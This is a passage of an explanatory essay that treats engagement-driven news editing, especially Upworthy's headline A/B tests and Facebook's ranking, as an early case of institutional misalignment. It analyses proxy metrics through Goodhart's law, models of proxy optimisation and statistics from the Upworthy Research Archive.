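# Editing News for Engagement as an Early Case of Institutional Misalignment

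## Newsroom metrics and the businesses that relied on them

Engagement-driven editing is the practice of choosing, wording and placing news stories according to how readers respond, as measured by clicks, shares, time spent on a page and similar numbers. Many online newsrooms came to work this way between about 2010 and 2018. Their editors used the numbers as proxy metrics, measurable stand-ins for a purpose that is hard to measure, in this case informing readers. Critics complained of "clickbait", headlines written mainly to win clicks. The episode may be an early case of institutional misalignment, a lasting gap between what an institution says it exists to do and what its people, rules and software together pursue. "Misalignment" comes from research on artificial intelligence, where it describes a system that pursues something other than what its designers intended.

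### Judging readers without data

Print editors had some audience data and mostly ignored it. Petre (2015), in *The Traffic Factories*, reviews fieldwork from newsrooms before the internet and reports that journalists took little interest in surveys, circulation figures or even letters. They pictured a typical reader, usually a relative, and trusted colleagues and bosses to recognise a good story. Zamith (2018), in *Quantified Audiences in News Production*, gives more weight to letters, along with the views of peers and friends, but agrees that journalists had a poor picture of their actual readers.

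In the 1930s, advertisers short of money demanded evidence that their spending worked, and news organisations began surveying readers systematically. Zamith finds that the professional culture of the time kept most of this research out of editorial decisions. In the 1970s, computers made larger datasets manageable, and managers hired consultants to help attract bigger audiences. Managers also let audience research influence editorial decisions more, over the objections of many reporters and junior editors.

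Reader surveys were hard to act on. In research for the Orange County Register, 59 per cent of readers said more explanation of complex issues would make them more likely to read the paper, according to a feature in American Journalism Review. But readers also seemed to want shorter stories. Kris McGrath, who moderated focus groups for a national editors' association in 1989, called the results "consistently contradictory".

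### Advertising by the thousand views

Newspapers could accept this vagueness because their advertisers accepted it. *The Story So Far* (Grueskin, Seave and Graves, 2011) reports that publishers sold advertising as if readers turned every page, and often counted up to 2.5 readers for each copy sold. By the early 1980s most American cities had a single daily paper, so a shop announcing a sale had few other places to advertise.

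Online advertisers could pay by the impression, meaning each time an ad appeared on a page. Prices are usually quoted as CPM, the cost per thousand impressions. Examiner.com, a site written by freelancers, drew about 65 million page views a month and charged CPMs of $3 to $5 for ordinary display ads. With one such ad on every page and every slot sold, that traffic would bring in $195,000 to $325,000 a month. Revenue would rise in proportion to page views, whatever the pages contained. Examiner.com also paid its writers by page views, at roughly $1 to $7.50 per thousand.

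Online advertising rates fell because anyone could add pages to the web at almost no cost, which created a glut of advertising space. Nick Denton, the owner of the blog network Gawker Media, said that since 2008 he had been earning half as much per page as in 2004. At the newspaper chain McClatchy, daily unique visitors to local sites grew 17.3 per cent in 2010, while digital revenue grew 2.4 per cent. When rates keep falling, a publisher needs more traffic each year to earn the same revenue. According to the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, most journalists understand that more page views bring more advertising money, even if few could say how much.

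Some publishers already doubted that volume was the right target. Grueskin and his co-authors describe sites that charged advertisers more to reach loyal readers. Michael Silberman, who ran New York Magazine's website, thought the right metric depended on who was paying. He wanted a larger audience first and told them that "engagement only makes sense in a subscription model".

### What each number counted

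A page view is a single load of a web page, and publishers took page views as a sign of how much people were reading. The Los Angeles Times had a record 195 million page views in March 2011, which its managing editor announced on the site. But the site's 33 million users averaged only about six pages each that month.

Unique visitors are the different people who come to a site in a given period, usually a month, and publishers used the figure to show the size of their audience. In practice the software counts browsers or devices, so a person with a phone and a laptop can count twice. So can someone who deletes cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. The total also doesn't show how much visitors differ in their habits. Grueskin and colleagues describe an unnamed East Coast newspaper whose site had about 450,000 unique visitors a month. Three-quarters of them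 came roughly once a month, and the most loyal 4 per cent produced 56 per cent of the page views.

The click-through rate is the number of clicks on a link divided by the number of times people were shown it, called impressions. It began in 1994 as a measure of whether an advertisement worked, and editors later used it to measure a headline's appeal. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reports 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks from the website Upworthy's many headline experiments, a click-through rate of about 1.5 per cent.

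Those experiments were A/B tests, in which the site showed different versions of an item to randomly assigned visitors and compared their responses. In one 2013 test, Upworthy tried three headlines with the same image. Because visitors were assigned at random, a large enough difference in clicks should reflect the headlines rather than differences between the groups of visitors.

A share is counted each time a reader passes a story on through a social network. Shares looked like better evidence than clicks because they suggested that someone had read the story and was recommending it. They were also rarer than clicks. Tony Haile, then chief executive of the analytics company Chartbeat, wrote in a 2014 essay for Time that articles with any social activity averaged one tweet and eight Facebook likes per hundred visitors.

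Two further measures, reach and referral traffic, describe a publisher's dependence on somebody else's platform. Reach is the number of people the platform shows the publisher's posts to, and publishers treat it as the size of their potential audience there. Referral traffic is the visits that arrive through links on another site, and it shows where readers come from. Both measures appear in *Facebook Friends?* (Gruen and Townes, 2018). In January 2018, Facebook's head of News Feed warned publishers that their reach might fall. That June, the online magazine Slate reported that Facebook was sending it less than a fifth as many people as about a year earlier.

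Engaged time is how long a reader appears to be active on a page. Chartbeat's *Where Views Fail and Why Measuring Your Audience's Time is So Important* explains that the company's software checks each visitor's browser every few seconds, first to see whether the tab is active and then for signs of activity such as mouse movement, typing or a playing video. Upworthy adopted its own version, called attention minutes. Chartbeat, which had a commercial interest in the claim, presented engaged time as a direct indicator of quality.

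### The organisations

Eli Pariser, formerly of the campaign group MoveOn.org, and Peter Koechley, formerly of the satirical newspaper The Onion, launched Upworthy in March 2012 to draw large audiences to "stuff that matters". *Is Upworthy Worthy of Your Attention?* (American Journalism Review, 2013) describes a staff of about 30 who found other people's videos and stories and helped them spread. *Upworthy gets $8 million, and what's wrong with that?* (Fortune, 2013) reports 8.7 million monthly unique visitors within six months and more than 22 million by September 2013. Pariser wanted the site to grow to serve its mission. Digiday quoted him as saying "to do that, we have to scale" at a time when Upworthy sold no advertising.

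Chartbeat sold newsrooms a live display of what readers were doing on their sites. By 2015 its clients included 80 per cent of the most-visited publishers in the United States, according to Petre. Petre's research inside Chartbeat and two of its customers is a main source on how staff used such displays.

Gawker Media, one of those customers, published blogs on subjects from gadgets to sport and built much of its identity on traffic figures. Denton paid writers partly by page views in the early years, and an office screen ranked the network's most popular posts.

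The New York Times was the other customer, and for years its newsroom representatives spoke almost scornfully of metrics. The paper paid for only the most basic version of Chartbeat until shortly before Petre's report, and it limited which reporters could see the numbers.

Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006 as a single page of updates about a user's friends. The feed later included posts from organisations, and many publishers came to rely on it for readers.

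### How a ranking algorithm learns from clicks

A ranking algorithm is the software that decides which posts each user sees and in what order. Arvind Narayanan describes how it works in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). The platform records what it showed each user and what the user did next. The software uses that record to estimate how likely a user is to respond to each post it could show them now. The estimate relies mainly on the assumption that people who have responded to the same posts before will probably do so again.

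Suppose Ana and Ben have clicked on many of the same stories. When Ana clicks on a new story that Ben has not seen, the software raises its estimate of the chance that Ben will click, perhaps from 2 to 6 per cent, and moves the story up his feed. If he clicks too, the estimate rises for everyone who resembles him. If several similar users in a row scroll past, the estimate falls and the story moves down. The software does not need information about the story's subject, and a record of clicks does not show whether Ana learned anything from it.

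In 2010 Facebook's engineers still set the main weights by hand, for instance scoring photos above text. The company later used machine learning to make the estimates. Narayanan explains that companies rely on engagement because, although they may want satisfied users or even civic benefits, they have no good way to measure how showing one post to one person at one moment contributes to those goals. Clicks and likes can be measured within seconds. Facebook therefore had its own proxy metric, and publishers who wanted reach had to do well on it.

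### Main dates, and the turn to subscriptions

- 2009: Facebook introduces the like button, which becomes its most important signal for ranking posts.
- 2010: Gawker Media switches its main measure from page views to unique visitors.
- March 2011: The New York Times announces its digital subscription plan.
- March 2012: Upworthy launches.
- January 2013 to April 2015: Upworthy runs the 32,487 experiments now in the public archive.
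- March 2014: Haile argues in Time for measuring attention. Poynter (2014), the journalism institute's site, notes that unique visitors and page views remain the industry's basic yardstick.
- March 2015: Koechley apologises for Upworthy's influence, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year".
- 2016: Facebook announces that it will reduce the visibility of headline styles associated with Upworthy.
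- 2017: Upworthy merges with the media company Good Worldwide.
- January 2018: Facebook gives posts from friends and family priority over posts from publishers.
- 2021 to 2025: Reactions to the Facebook posts of 40 news organisations fall by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, then rise in early 2025, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

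Between about 2015 and 2020, many newsrooms also shifted their goal from page views to paying subscribers. The New York Times is the clearest case. Its 2014 internal report on innovation dealt largely with spreading stories through social media, according to Digiday's *NY Times' internal report* (2017). Its successor, *Journalism That Stands Apart*, published in January 2017, described a "subscription-first business" that was not "trying to win a pageviews arms race". The company aimed to double its digital revenue by 2020 and did so a year early, passing $800 million in 2019, as Nieman Lab's *Readers reign supreme, and other takeaways from The New York Times* (2020) reported. By November 2020 it had more than 7 million subscribers, and its digital subscriptions were bringing in more revenue than its print ones, according to Nieman Lab's *For the first time, The New York Times digital subscriptions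 generate more* (2020). A subscriber count is also a proxy metric, though paying for a newspaper takes more commitment than clicking on a headline.

### The question for an audit

Social scientists had warned about relying on such numbers long before newsrooms had dashboards. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalls what became known by that name as a "humorous, throwaway line" about failed monetary targets. The psychologist Donald Campbell set out a similar principle, now called Campbell's law, in a 1970s paper on evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more people base decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

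An audit is a reasonable way to find out whether decisions about headlines and stories in online news moved toward whatever raised the metrics and away from informing readers. If they did, it should also establish when the shift began to harm readers and how much of the shift came from the tests, the staff or Facebook. The evidence comes from Upworthy's experiments, researchers' observations in newsrooms, and publishers' traffic before and after Facebook changed its feed. This evidence can settle the question only when compared with a publisher's stated purpose, because a site that set out to amuse people and did so has not drifted.

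## Stating the goal and working out when a metric harms it

An auditor of a metric begins by writing down the organisation's stated purpose, the number it uses to judge its work, and whatever matters to the purpose but doesn't affect the number. The last list is the most useful, because anything on it can get worse while the number goes up.

### Purpose, metric and omissions

In its launch post, Upworthy gave its mission as helping people find "important content that is as fun to share" as a silly video. The site complained in its founding statement, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, that things online are "usually either awesome or meaningful" and promised a little of both. Koechley, the co-founder, thought the move from newspapers to news feeds would leave important stories behind because they "aren't naturally shaped to be shareable". He explained this in *If a million people saw this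 story*, published by Matter, a startup accelerator for media companies. The question in the full title, whether the world would be better if a million people saw this story, is a fair test of Upworthy's purpose.

Upworthy's main metric in its headline tests, the click-through rate, tracks the part of its goal about reaching a million people but not the part about making the world better. A click does not show whether the headline was accurate, whether the viewer finished the video or learned anything from it, or whether the subject deserved the attention. Upworthy conceded part of this when it adopted attention minutes. In the announcement, which Nieman Lab (2014) quoted, the company said it wanted a metric that rewarded content people found valuable, "not just stuff they click on a lot".

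Upworthy's staff judged a story's importance before any test began. Former employees told Matias and colleagues that staff first looked for material that was "awesome, meaningful, and visual", then wrote competing packages, Upworthy's word for combinations of headline and image. All the packages in a test led to the same story, so a single test could not make the story less important. But a less informative headline could win, and over many tests staff could learn which stories to look for.

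A general newspaper's purpose is to inform readers about public affairs, including matters they would not have looked for. Page views and unique visitors don't measure whether readers understood the story, whether it was accurate, or whether anyone covered the planning committee. They also leave out benefits to people who never visit the site, such as residents of a town whose officials behave better because a reporter is watching. An interviewee in American Journalism Review's *The Pageview is Passé* (2014) wanted to use data to "maximize the number of readers exposed to challenging, important coverage". That goal also involves counting readers, but only for stories an editor has already judged worth reading, whereas a site-wide total of page views includes every story.

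### What happens to the things a metric omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens to whatever a metric leaves out. The paper is about AI systems, but its model applies to any process that keeps pushing a metric up.

They describe the world as a list of L features, each of which somebody values. True utility, the measure of how good things are overall, rises when any feature rises. The proxy depends on only some of the features. Resources are limited, so past some point one feature can rise only if another falls, and each feature has a lowest possible value. Their main finding about omissions is that if optimisation settles at a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its minimum.

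To prove this, suppose an omitted feature is still above its minimum at the final state. Lowering it slightly frees resources and leaves the proxy unchanged. Spending those resources on a feature that the proxy includes raises the proxy. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum, and optimisation would have continued.

Their own example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and value is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. If no score can go below zero, the best result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. A designer who maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 on each, zero on the other two, and a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, overall value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The same happened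 with every other pair, so a metric made of diversity and well-being would eventually have failed too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a stronger result, that optimising an incomplete proxy can make things worse without limit. The result requires a condition called compactness, which means roughly that moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. It also requires that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

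### Neth's criticism, with editors' effort as the example

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the finding about omitted features but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. Neth objects that the theorem shows only what would happen if omitted features could fall very low, which may not be possible in practice. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a floor, meaning a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can still fail in a world with such a limit.

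Neth's example uses happiness and beauty, and it carries over to a newsroom. Let x be the clickability of what editors publish and y its substance. Each extra point of either doubles the effort it takes, and the newsroom has 20 units of effort:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x and y at least 0, and value = x + y.

The best plan is to spend 10 units on each, which gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and a value of about 6.64. Editors who maximise x alone end with y = 0. Zero substance still costs one unit, which leaves 19 for x, so x and the value are both about 4.25.

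Whether that counts as harm depends on where the editors started. Suppose they began at (3,3) and used up their spare effort before cutting substance:

| Clickability x | Substance y | Value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Proxy failure, the point past which raising the proxy harms the purpose, comes at x ≈ 3.58. Until then, raising it helps. The final quarter-point gain in clickability comes with a two-point drop in substance.

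Editors who start at (2,2), with a value of 4, finish slightly better off at 4.25. But they have far more spare effort, and could reach (4,2), with a value of 6, before reducing substance. An auditor who compared only the start and the end would record a gain of 0.25 and miss the loss of 1.75 from the peak.

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. Minimal Balance holds when every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. The newsroom meets this condition because its best plan has y ≈ 3.32. Maximising clicks will therefore miss the best result, but it could still improve on the present. Actual Balance is stricter. It requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. A newsroom at (3,3) meets this condition, since no plan without substance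 has a value above 4.25, but a newsroom at (2,2) does not.

Actual Balance gives the auditor a practical way to check, which is to ask whether the most clickable output imaginable, with no substance, would be worse than what the newsroom publishes today. The answer is surely yes for a newspaper that already does serious reporting, but it is less obvious for a site that started out with little substance or clickability.

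The answer also depends on adding x and y, which counts clicks in full even when a story has no substance. If the purpose is to inform people, multiplying may be more realistic, because a story informs nobody if it has no readers or no substance. Value then falls to zero when substance does, and maximising clicks leaves editors worse off from either starting point.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible value minus the value reached by pursuing the proxy, here about 2.4. It is also the most value that editors should be willing to give up to measure and pursue true value instead. Actual proxy loss is the starting value minus the final value. It is 1.75 for the newsroom that starts at (3,3) and −0.25, a small gain, for the one that starts at (2,2).

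One remedy, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is to hold the omitted features constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the newsroom, that means keeping y at 3 and stopping at x ≈ 3.58. Upworthy's rule of picking meaningful material before testing it was a rough version of this, provided staff kept to it as traffic grew. Neth doubts that anyone can reliably hold constant what they can't measure. He finds it more plausible to stop when things seem to be getting worse. He admits this is difficult too, since harm may appear late or have another cause, and institutions can have reasons to continue regardless. For example, a publisher that earns money on every page view has a financial reason to continue.

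These long-run results don't show how quickly a newsroom would approach the bottom row of the table, or whether it would go out of business first.

### Four ways a proxy stops working

The effort model describes one way a metric can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, building on Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). Each has a counterpart in newsrooms.

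The **regressional** variant occurs because a proxy is the goal plus some error, so whoever picks the highest score also picks a large error. The headline that wins a test has probably won partly by luck and partly through something unrelated to informing readers, such as a celebrity's name, so its value is usually lower than its click rate suggests. Garrabrant considers this variant the mildest and the hardest to avoid. When it is the only problem, the highest-scoring headline is still the best choice.

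An **extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Many editors came to believe that vaguer headlines won more clicks, and so used vagueness as a proxy for clicks. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) tested this on 8,977 of Upworthy's experiments, using software to score how concrete each headline's words were. Making a headline more concrete lowered its click rate when the headlines in the test were already concrete, but raised it when they were very vague. An editor who kept making headlines vaguer would eventually have lost clicks.

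In the **causal** case, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. If a site splits a ten-paragraph article across ten pages, a reader who finishes it generates ten page views instead of one but learns nothing extra. Digiday remarked that publishers "haven't been shy about manipulating" page views and unique visitors. Garrabrant notes that the causal problem disappears when people only choose among existing options. It can therefore arise when an editor writes new headlines to imitate past winners, but not when the editor picks the best of five finished ones.

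In an **adversarial** failure, people with their own goals adapt to the metric. Publishers who wanted reach on Facebook needed clicks, and many adopted curiosity-gap headlines, which withhold a key fact so that the reader must click to learn it. The more they did this, the less Facebook could learn from clicks about what users valued. The same thing can happen inside a publisher, as when Examiner.com paid its writers by the page view. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures caused by such incentives "cobra effects", after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the money the authorities paid for dead ones.

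The categories overlap. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also argues that "adversarial" is too broad and that "regressional" is far from what Goodhart originally meant. The second objection seems historically correct, but an auditor still has reason to keep the regressional category because it explains disappointing results that don't require editors to change how they choose.

### What picking the best of several headlines does to value

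A short calculation shows how much choosing headlines by clicks should help or hurt. It measures optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for a high score, by the number of headlines, n, from which editors pick the highest-scoring one.

We can score each headline for clicks and for value, both in standard deviations from the mean. We assume the scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and average value changes in a straight line as clicks rise. The most-clicked of five headlines has an average click score of 1.16, and the most-clicked of 25 has an average of 1.97. The expected gain in value is the average click score multiplied by r, the correlation between clicks and value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same proportional relationship for the extreme end of the normal case.

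| Correlation r | Change in value, best of 5 | Change in value, best of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.35 | −0.59 |

If r is 0.5, readers get half the improvement that the click figures suggest, and testing more headlines keeps helping them. If r is zero, the newsroom gets more clicks without any benefit to readers. If r is negative, testing more headlines does readers more harm, even as the dashboard shows larger gains in clicks.

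Both values of n come from Upworthy's practice. The company told its writers to draft 25 headlines for each story, and according to Nieman Lab it tested an average of 4.3. Staff used their judgement to choose which ones to test, so the pressure toward clicks was between the two columns, depending on how well staff could guess what people would click.

There is reason to suspect that r was negative for at least one part of the purpose. More than 98% of impressions in Upworthy's tests brought no click, so the person saw the headline at most. Those people could learn the key fact only if the headline stated it. If withholding the fact also wins clicks, then gaining clicks this way leaves nearly everyone who sees the headline less informed. The few who click may still learn something important that they would otherwise have missed.

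Under the normal assumption, value either keeps rising with n or falls from the start, so reproducing the rise and fall in the effort model requires other assumptions. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the gap between proxy and goal is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are far more common than under a bell curve, and large gaps go with low value. Selecting hard enough for the proxy then drives expected value to its minimum. Viral traffic, where a few stories get most of the clicks, may be closer to this than to a bell curve. They also show that even in the harmless normal case, the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the very highest scorers. An auditor who examined only Upworthy's biggest hits might therefore find no link between clicks and value even if choosing by clicks had helped.

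Nobody can calculate r from Upworthy's archive alone, because it records clicks for each package but not value. An auditor would need to score a sample of headlines for value, for instance by asking people what they learned from the headline and the story. One such study would not be enough, because a correlation in ordinary data does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks from AI, makes this point and recommends checking proxies under the selection they will face. For a newsroom, that means measuring r again after writers have spent some months learning which headlines win.

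## Examining how Upworthy's headline tests chose winners

With Upworthy's help, academics published the results of its headline tests in 2021 as the Upworthy Research Archive. The archive covers 32,487 tests of 150,817 packages, which drew 8,182,674 clicks from 538,272,878 views. Matias, who co-led the project, thinks it may be the largest open archive of randomised trials in the social sciences.

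### From 25 drafts to one headline

In 2012 Nieman Lab published one of the 25-headline lists that Upworthy required from its writers, whom it called curators. The list was for a video in which Congressman Luis Gutierrez used photographs of celebrities to attack Arizona's "show me your papers" law. One draft named both the law and the congressman, and several others wrongly called him a senator. Upworthy chose "What Are Selena Gomez And Justin Bieber Doing In The House Of Representatives?", so people who saw only the headline learned nothing about the law.

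Staff then combined the most promising drafts with images and loaded the packages into an internal system called the Farm. Matias and colleagues explain that staff rarely tested every combination. With four headlines and two images, for instance, they might test only four of the eight possible packages. If the winner and the runner-up differed in both headline and image, nobody could tell which had caused the result.

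When a browser requested a page, the website's software picked one of the packages at random and offered it as something to read next. The package usually appeared in a sidebar but sometimes at the bottom of the page, where some visitors never saw it. The software counted a view for those visitors too, which lowered the measured click rates but should have affected all the packages in a test about equally.

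Upworthy ran one test at a time across the whole site, so the participants were whoever was visiting. Many had followed a link a friend had shared. Staff believed that a popular story about a celebrity could fill the site with that celebrity's fans, who would then make up most of the participants in the current test. The winning headline would have to attract people scrolling through Facebook, but they took part only if they had already clicked through to Upworthy.

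Tests had no fixed length or required number of viewers. An editor followed the results on a dashboard and stopped the test when satisfied, then either chose a package for use across the site or changed the packages and started a new test. Editors were free to choose any package but usually took the top scorer.

Even a small improvement in clicks could greatly increase a story's readership if it carried over to Facebook. Upworthy told Digiday that testing could find a headline that would reach five, ten or twenty times as many people. Gains that large are possible because sharing compounds. If every 100 readers of a story bring in 90 more, who bring in another 81, and so on, the story ends up with ten times its original readership. If a better headline raises the 90 by 5 per cent, to 94.5, and later rounds grow at the same rate, the total rises to about 18 times. Upworthy measured this spread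 and said it had followed some stories through more than twenty rounds of sharing.

### The "significance" score

The dashboard showed each package's views and clicks, along with a score labelled "significance". To calculate the score, the software compared the package's click rate on each page where it appeared with the combined rate of all the packages that had appeared on that page in earlier tests, then merged thousands of these comparisons. The score did not measure statistical significance, which means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Upworthy's engineers kept changing the formula, so scores from 2013 and 2015 may not be comparable.

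Those earlier packages generally advertised other stories, so a mediocre headline on a popular subject could score well, as could every other headline in its test. Editors needed to know whether the leading headline was really better than the runner-up, but they could not tell this from the score.

Matias and colleagues also found that staff had no concept of a control group, which in a headline test might have been a plain summary of the story. Staff tested only the headlines they expected to do best, so they could learn which of these won but not how many more clicks any of them got than a plain summary would have. Upworthy also did no power analysis, which is calculating in advance how many viewers a test needs to detect a difference of a given size.

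Letting editors stop a test at will creates another problem, because click rates fluctuate and an editor may stop when a favourite happens to be ahead. If two headlines are equally good and an editor checks the results ten times at regular intervals, stopping as soon as the difference passes the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the editor will declare a winner about 19 per cent of the time. Upworthy's editors had no such threshold, so their error rate is unknown. They were not alone in misreading tests. Kohavi (2025) describes misleading statistical ideas that even vendors of testing tools have promoted.

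### How much of a win was luck

The average package had about 3,570 views, and visitors clicked 1.52 per cent of the time, which comes to 54 clicks. The standard error, meaning the typical size of the chance error in a measured click rate, is

√(0.0152 × 0.9848 / 3,570) ≈ 0.00205, or about 0.2 percentage points.

Suppose an editor tests five equally good headlines. Their measured click rates will still differ, and on average the highest will be 1.16 standard errors, or about 0.24 percentage points, above the true rate. The winner will appear to have a click rate of 1.76 per cent, 16 per cent better than average, although it is no better than the others.

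Some real differences were much larger than this. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the results of several tests. In one, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work had a click rate of 0.92 per cent, while one appealing to their support for the troops had 0.21 per cent. If each headline had an average number of views, chance would almost never produce that gap. In a test about cannabis, the top two headlines had rates of 0.94 and 0.79 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

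A power analysis would have shown Upworthy that its typical test could reliably detect only large differences between headlines. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent improvement on a 1.5 per cent click rate, at the usual significance threshold, a test needs about 108,000 views of each headline. Upworthy's tests averaged 3,570, about a thirtieth of that. With so few views, a test could reliably distinguish a headline with a 1.5 per cent click rate only from one with a rate of about 2.4 per cent or more.

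Chance errors weaken selection without pushing it in any particular direction. If the true click rates in a test varied about as much as the chance errors did, picking the headline with the highest measured click rate would achieve 71 per cent of the improvement possible with error-free measurement. Upworthy therefore selected for clicks less strongly than the number of headlines in its tests would suggest. But over more than 30,000 tests, weak selection could still favour one style over another.

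Curators can also draw false lessons from chance results. If a question headline wins by 16 per cent through luck, its curator may conclude that questions work and write more of them.

### Labels in place of scores

Upworthy's testing system once gave curators detailed figures for each option. The company decided that these figures influenced curators too much and replaced them with labels such as "bestish" and "very likely worse". Nitsuh Abebe, who visited the company for New York magazine, described the change in *Watching Team Upworthy Work Is Enough to Make You a Cynic* (2014), a long extract of which appeared on the blog Balloon Juice.

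Daniel Mintz, Upworthy's director of business intelligence, gave a similar account in a talk at Columbia Journalism School. GIJN's *For measuring impact of journalism and advocacy data is not just data* quotes him saying that staff fought to keep the data and that the company hid it "because it's just distracting". Curators sometimes got a photograph of Mintz giving a thumbs up or thumbs down instead of the data. Matias and colleagues describe editors who could see the counts, so the company may have hidden them only from curators, or only for part of the period.

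The labels had some statistical merit, because "bestish" fairly describes a headline whose lead could be luck, whereas a figure like 1.76 per cent looks more exact than it is. They may also have made it easier for curators to choose a headline that came second. But the labels still ranked headlines by clicks and gave curators no new information about whether readers had found the story worthwhile.

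### Seven thousand suspect tests

Many of the headline tests Upworthy ran between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014 were probably not properly randomised. In a correction to their original paper, Matias, Munger and colleagues report that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 per cent of the archive.

The evidence was that packages in the same test had received suspiciously different numbers of views. If software assigns five packages at random with equal chances, each should get close to a fifth of the views. An imbalance too large to plausibly be due to chance is called a sample ratio mismatch. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) compares it to a fever because both have many possible causes. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) treats checking for it as necessary for companies that automate their experiments.

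The most likely cause is a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages so that a site can handle many visitors at once. Upworthy's own software seems to have randomised correctly, but the cache apparently stored a page with one package and served that copy to everyone until it expired, then fetched a copy with another package. Every visitor might have seen one headline for a while, and then every visitor might have seen the other. If a celebrity story became popular in between, different audiences would have seen the two headlines.

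The imbalance varied with the hour at which a test began, which fits this explanation. Former engineers suggested it, but they could not recall a specific fault or repair. Academics had inspected Upworthy's code and simulated its random assignment before publishing the archive, but they could not have seen the problem because the cache belonged to an outside company.

Two other researchers, Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson, reported the problem. According to the guide to the Upworthy Research Archive, the team made its findings public in June 2024, more than ten years after the fault ended. The formal notice, *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024), followed on 11 July. It advises anyone studying cause and effect to leave out every test from the affected period.

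The team contacted seven groups that had published causal research from the archive, and they redid their analyses without the suspect tests. None of their findings changed materially. Matias thinks this is because the suspect tests were a minority, and a result that holds across more than 25,000 experiments is hard to overturn with a few thousand others.

Upworthy's editors had no such protection, because they chose each winner from the results of a single test. The affected period also included the site's most spectacular growth, and by the end of 2013 people were calling it the fastest-growing media company in the world. Many of its tests at the time may have measured differences between audiences as much as between headlines, which makes it harder to credit the growth to accurate testing. Even if the tests were poor at picking winners, drafting 25 headlines could still have helped, and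 so could a favourable Facebook algorithm.

### Which headlines won

Researchers can detect small effects by pooling thousands of tests. The archive's creators released a sample first and required researchers to submit their plans for peer review before seeing most of the rest. This makes it harder to try many explanations and report whichever fits.

Robertson and colleagues used this procedure to study emotional words. They kept the 12,448 tests that compared different headlines, with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million views in total. They identified positive and negative words with a standard dictionary, then used a statistical model to estimate the words' effect among headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These changes are relative, so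 at the average click rate of 1.39 per cent, one more negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 views.

Sad words raised click rates, fearful words lowered them, and angry words had no clear effect. Negative words helped most in headlines for stories about government and the economy, which attracted fewer clicks in general. A curator trying to interest people in politics would therefore have gained the most from negative wording.

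*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same test and with the same image. The researchers favoured pairs with a clear difference in clicks. The table converts their estimates into the chance that a headline with a given feature beat one without it, if the two were otherwise alike.

| Feature that only one headline had | Chance that it won |
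|---|---|
| "I", "me" or "my" | 56% |
| "He", "she", "it" and similar | 55% |
| A negative-emotion word | 54% |
| "A" or "an" | 53% |
| "They", "them" and similar | 52% |
| Greater length | 52% |
| "We", "us" or "our" | 46% |

One winning headline that Robertson and colleagues reproduce has several of these features. It begins with "I", mentions an unnamed "she" and ends with "But It Still Crushed Me". Its click rate was 1.10 per cent, against 0.66 per cent for the weakest of its three rivals.

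Even so, this kind of wording explained little. Using all the features together, the model of Gligorić and colleagues identified the better headline 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It reached only 58 per cent on the pairs with the largest differences in clicks. The two studies also differ on positive words. Gligorić and colleagues found no reliable effect, perhaps because they recorded only whether a headline contained any positive words, whereas Robertson and colleagues measured the share of words that were positive.

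It is also unclear how far the results apply to newspapers. *Reading dies in complexity* analyses 7,371 headline tests at The Washington Post from 2021 and 2022 and finds that readers preferred simple writing. In Upworthy's tests, Robertson and colleagues found a slight advantage for simpler headlines, but Gligorić and colleagues found no clear benefit.

A preference for negative words is weak evidence that Upworthy drifted from its mission. In a response to the research, Upworthy pointed out that its mission includes drawing attention to problems that are not uplifting. A story about injustice may need a sad headline, but a headline that withholds the story's main fact is harder to defend.

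### Vagueness and the curiosity gap

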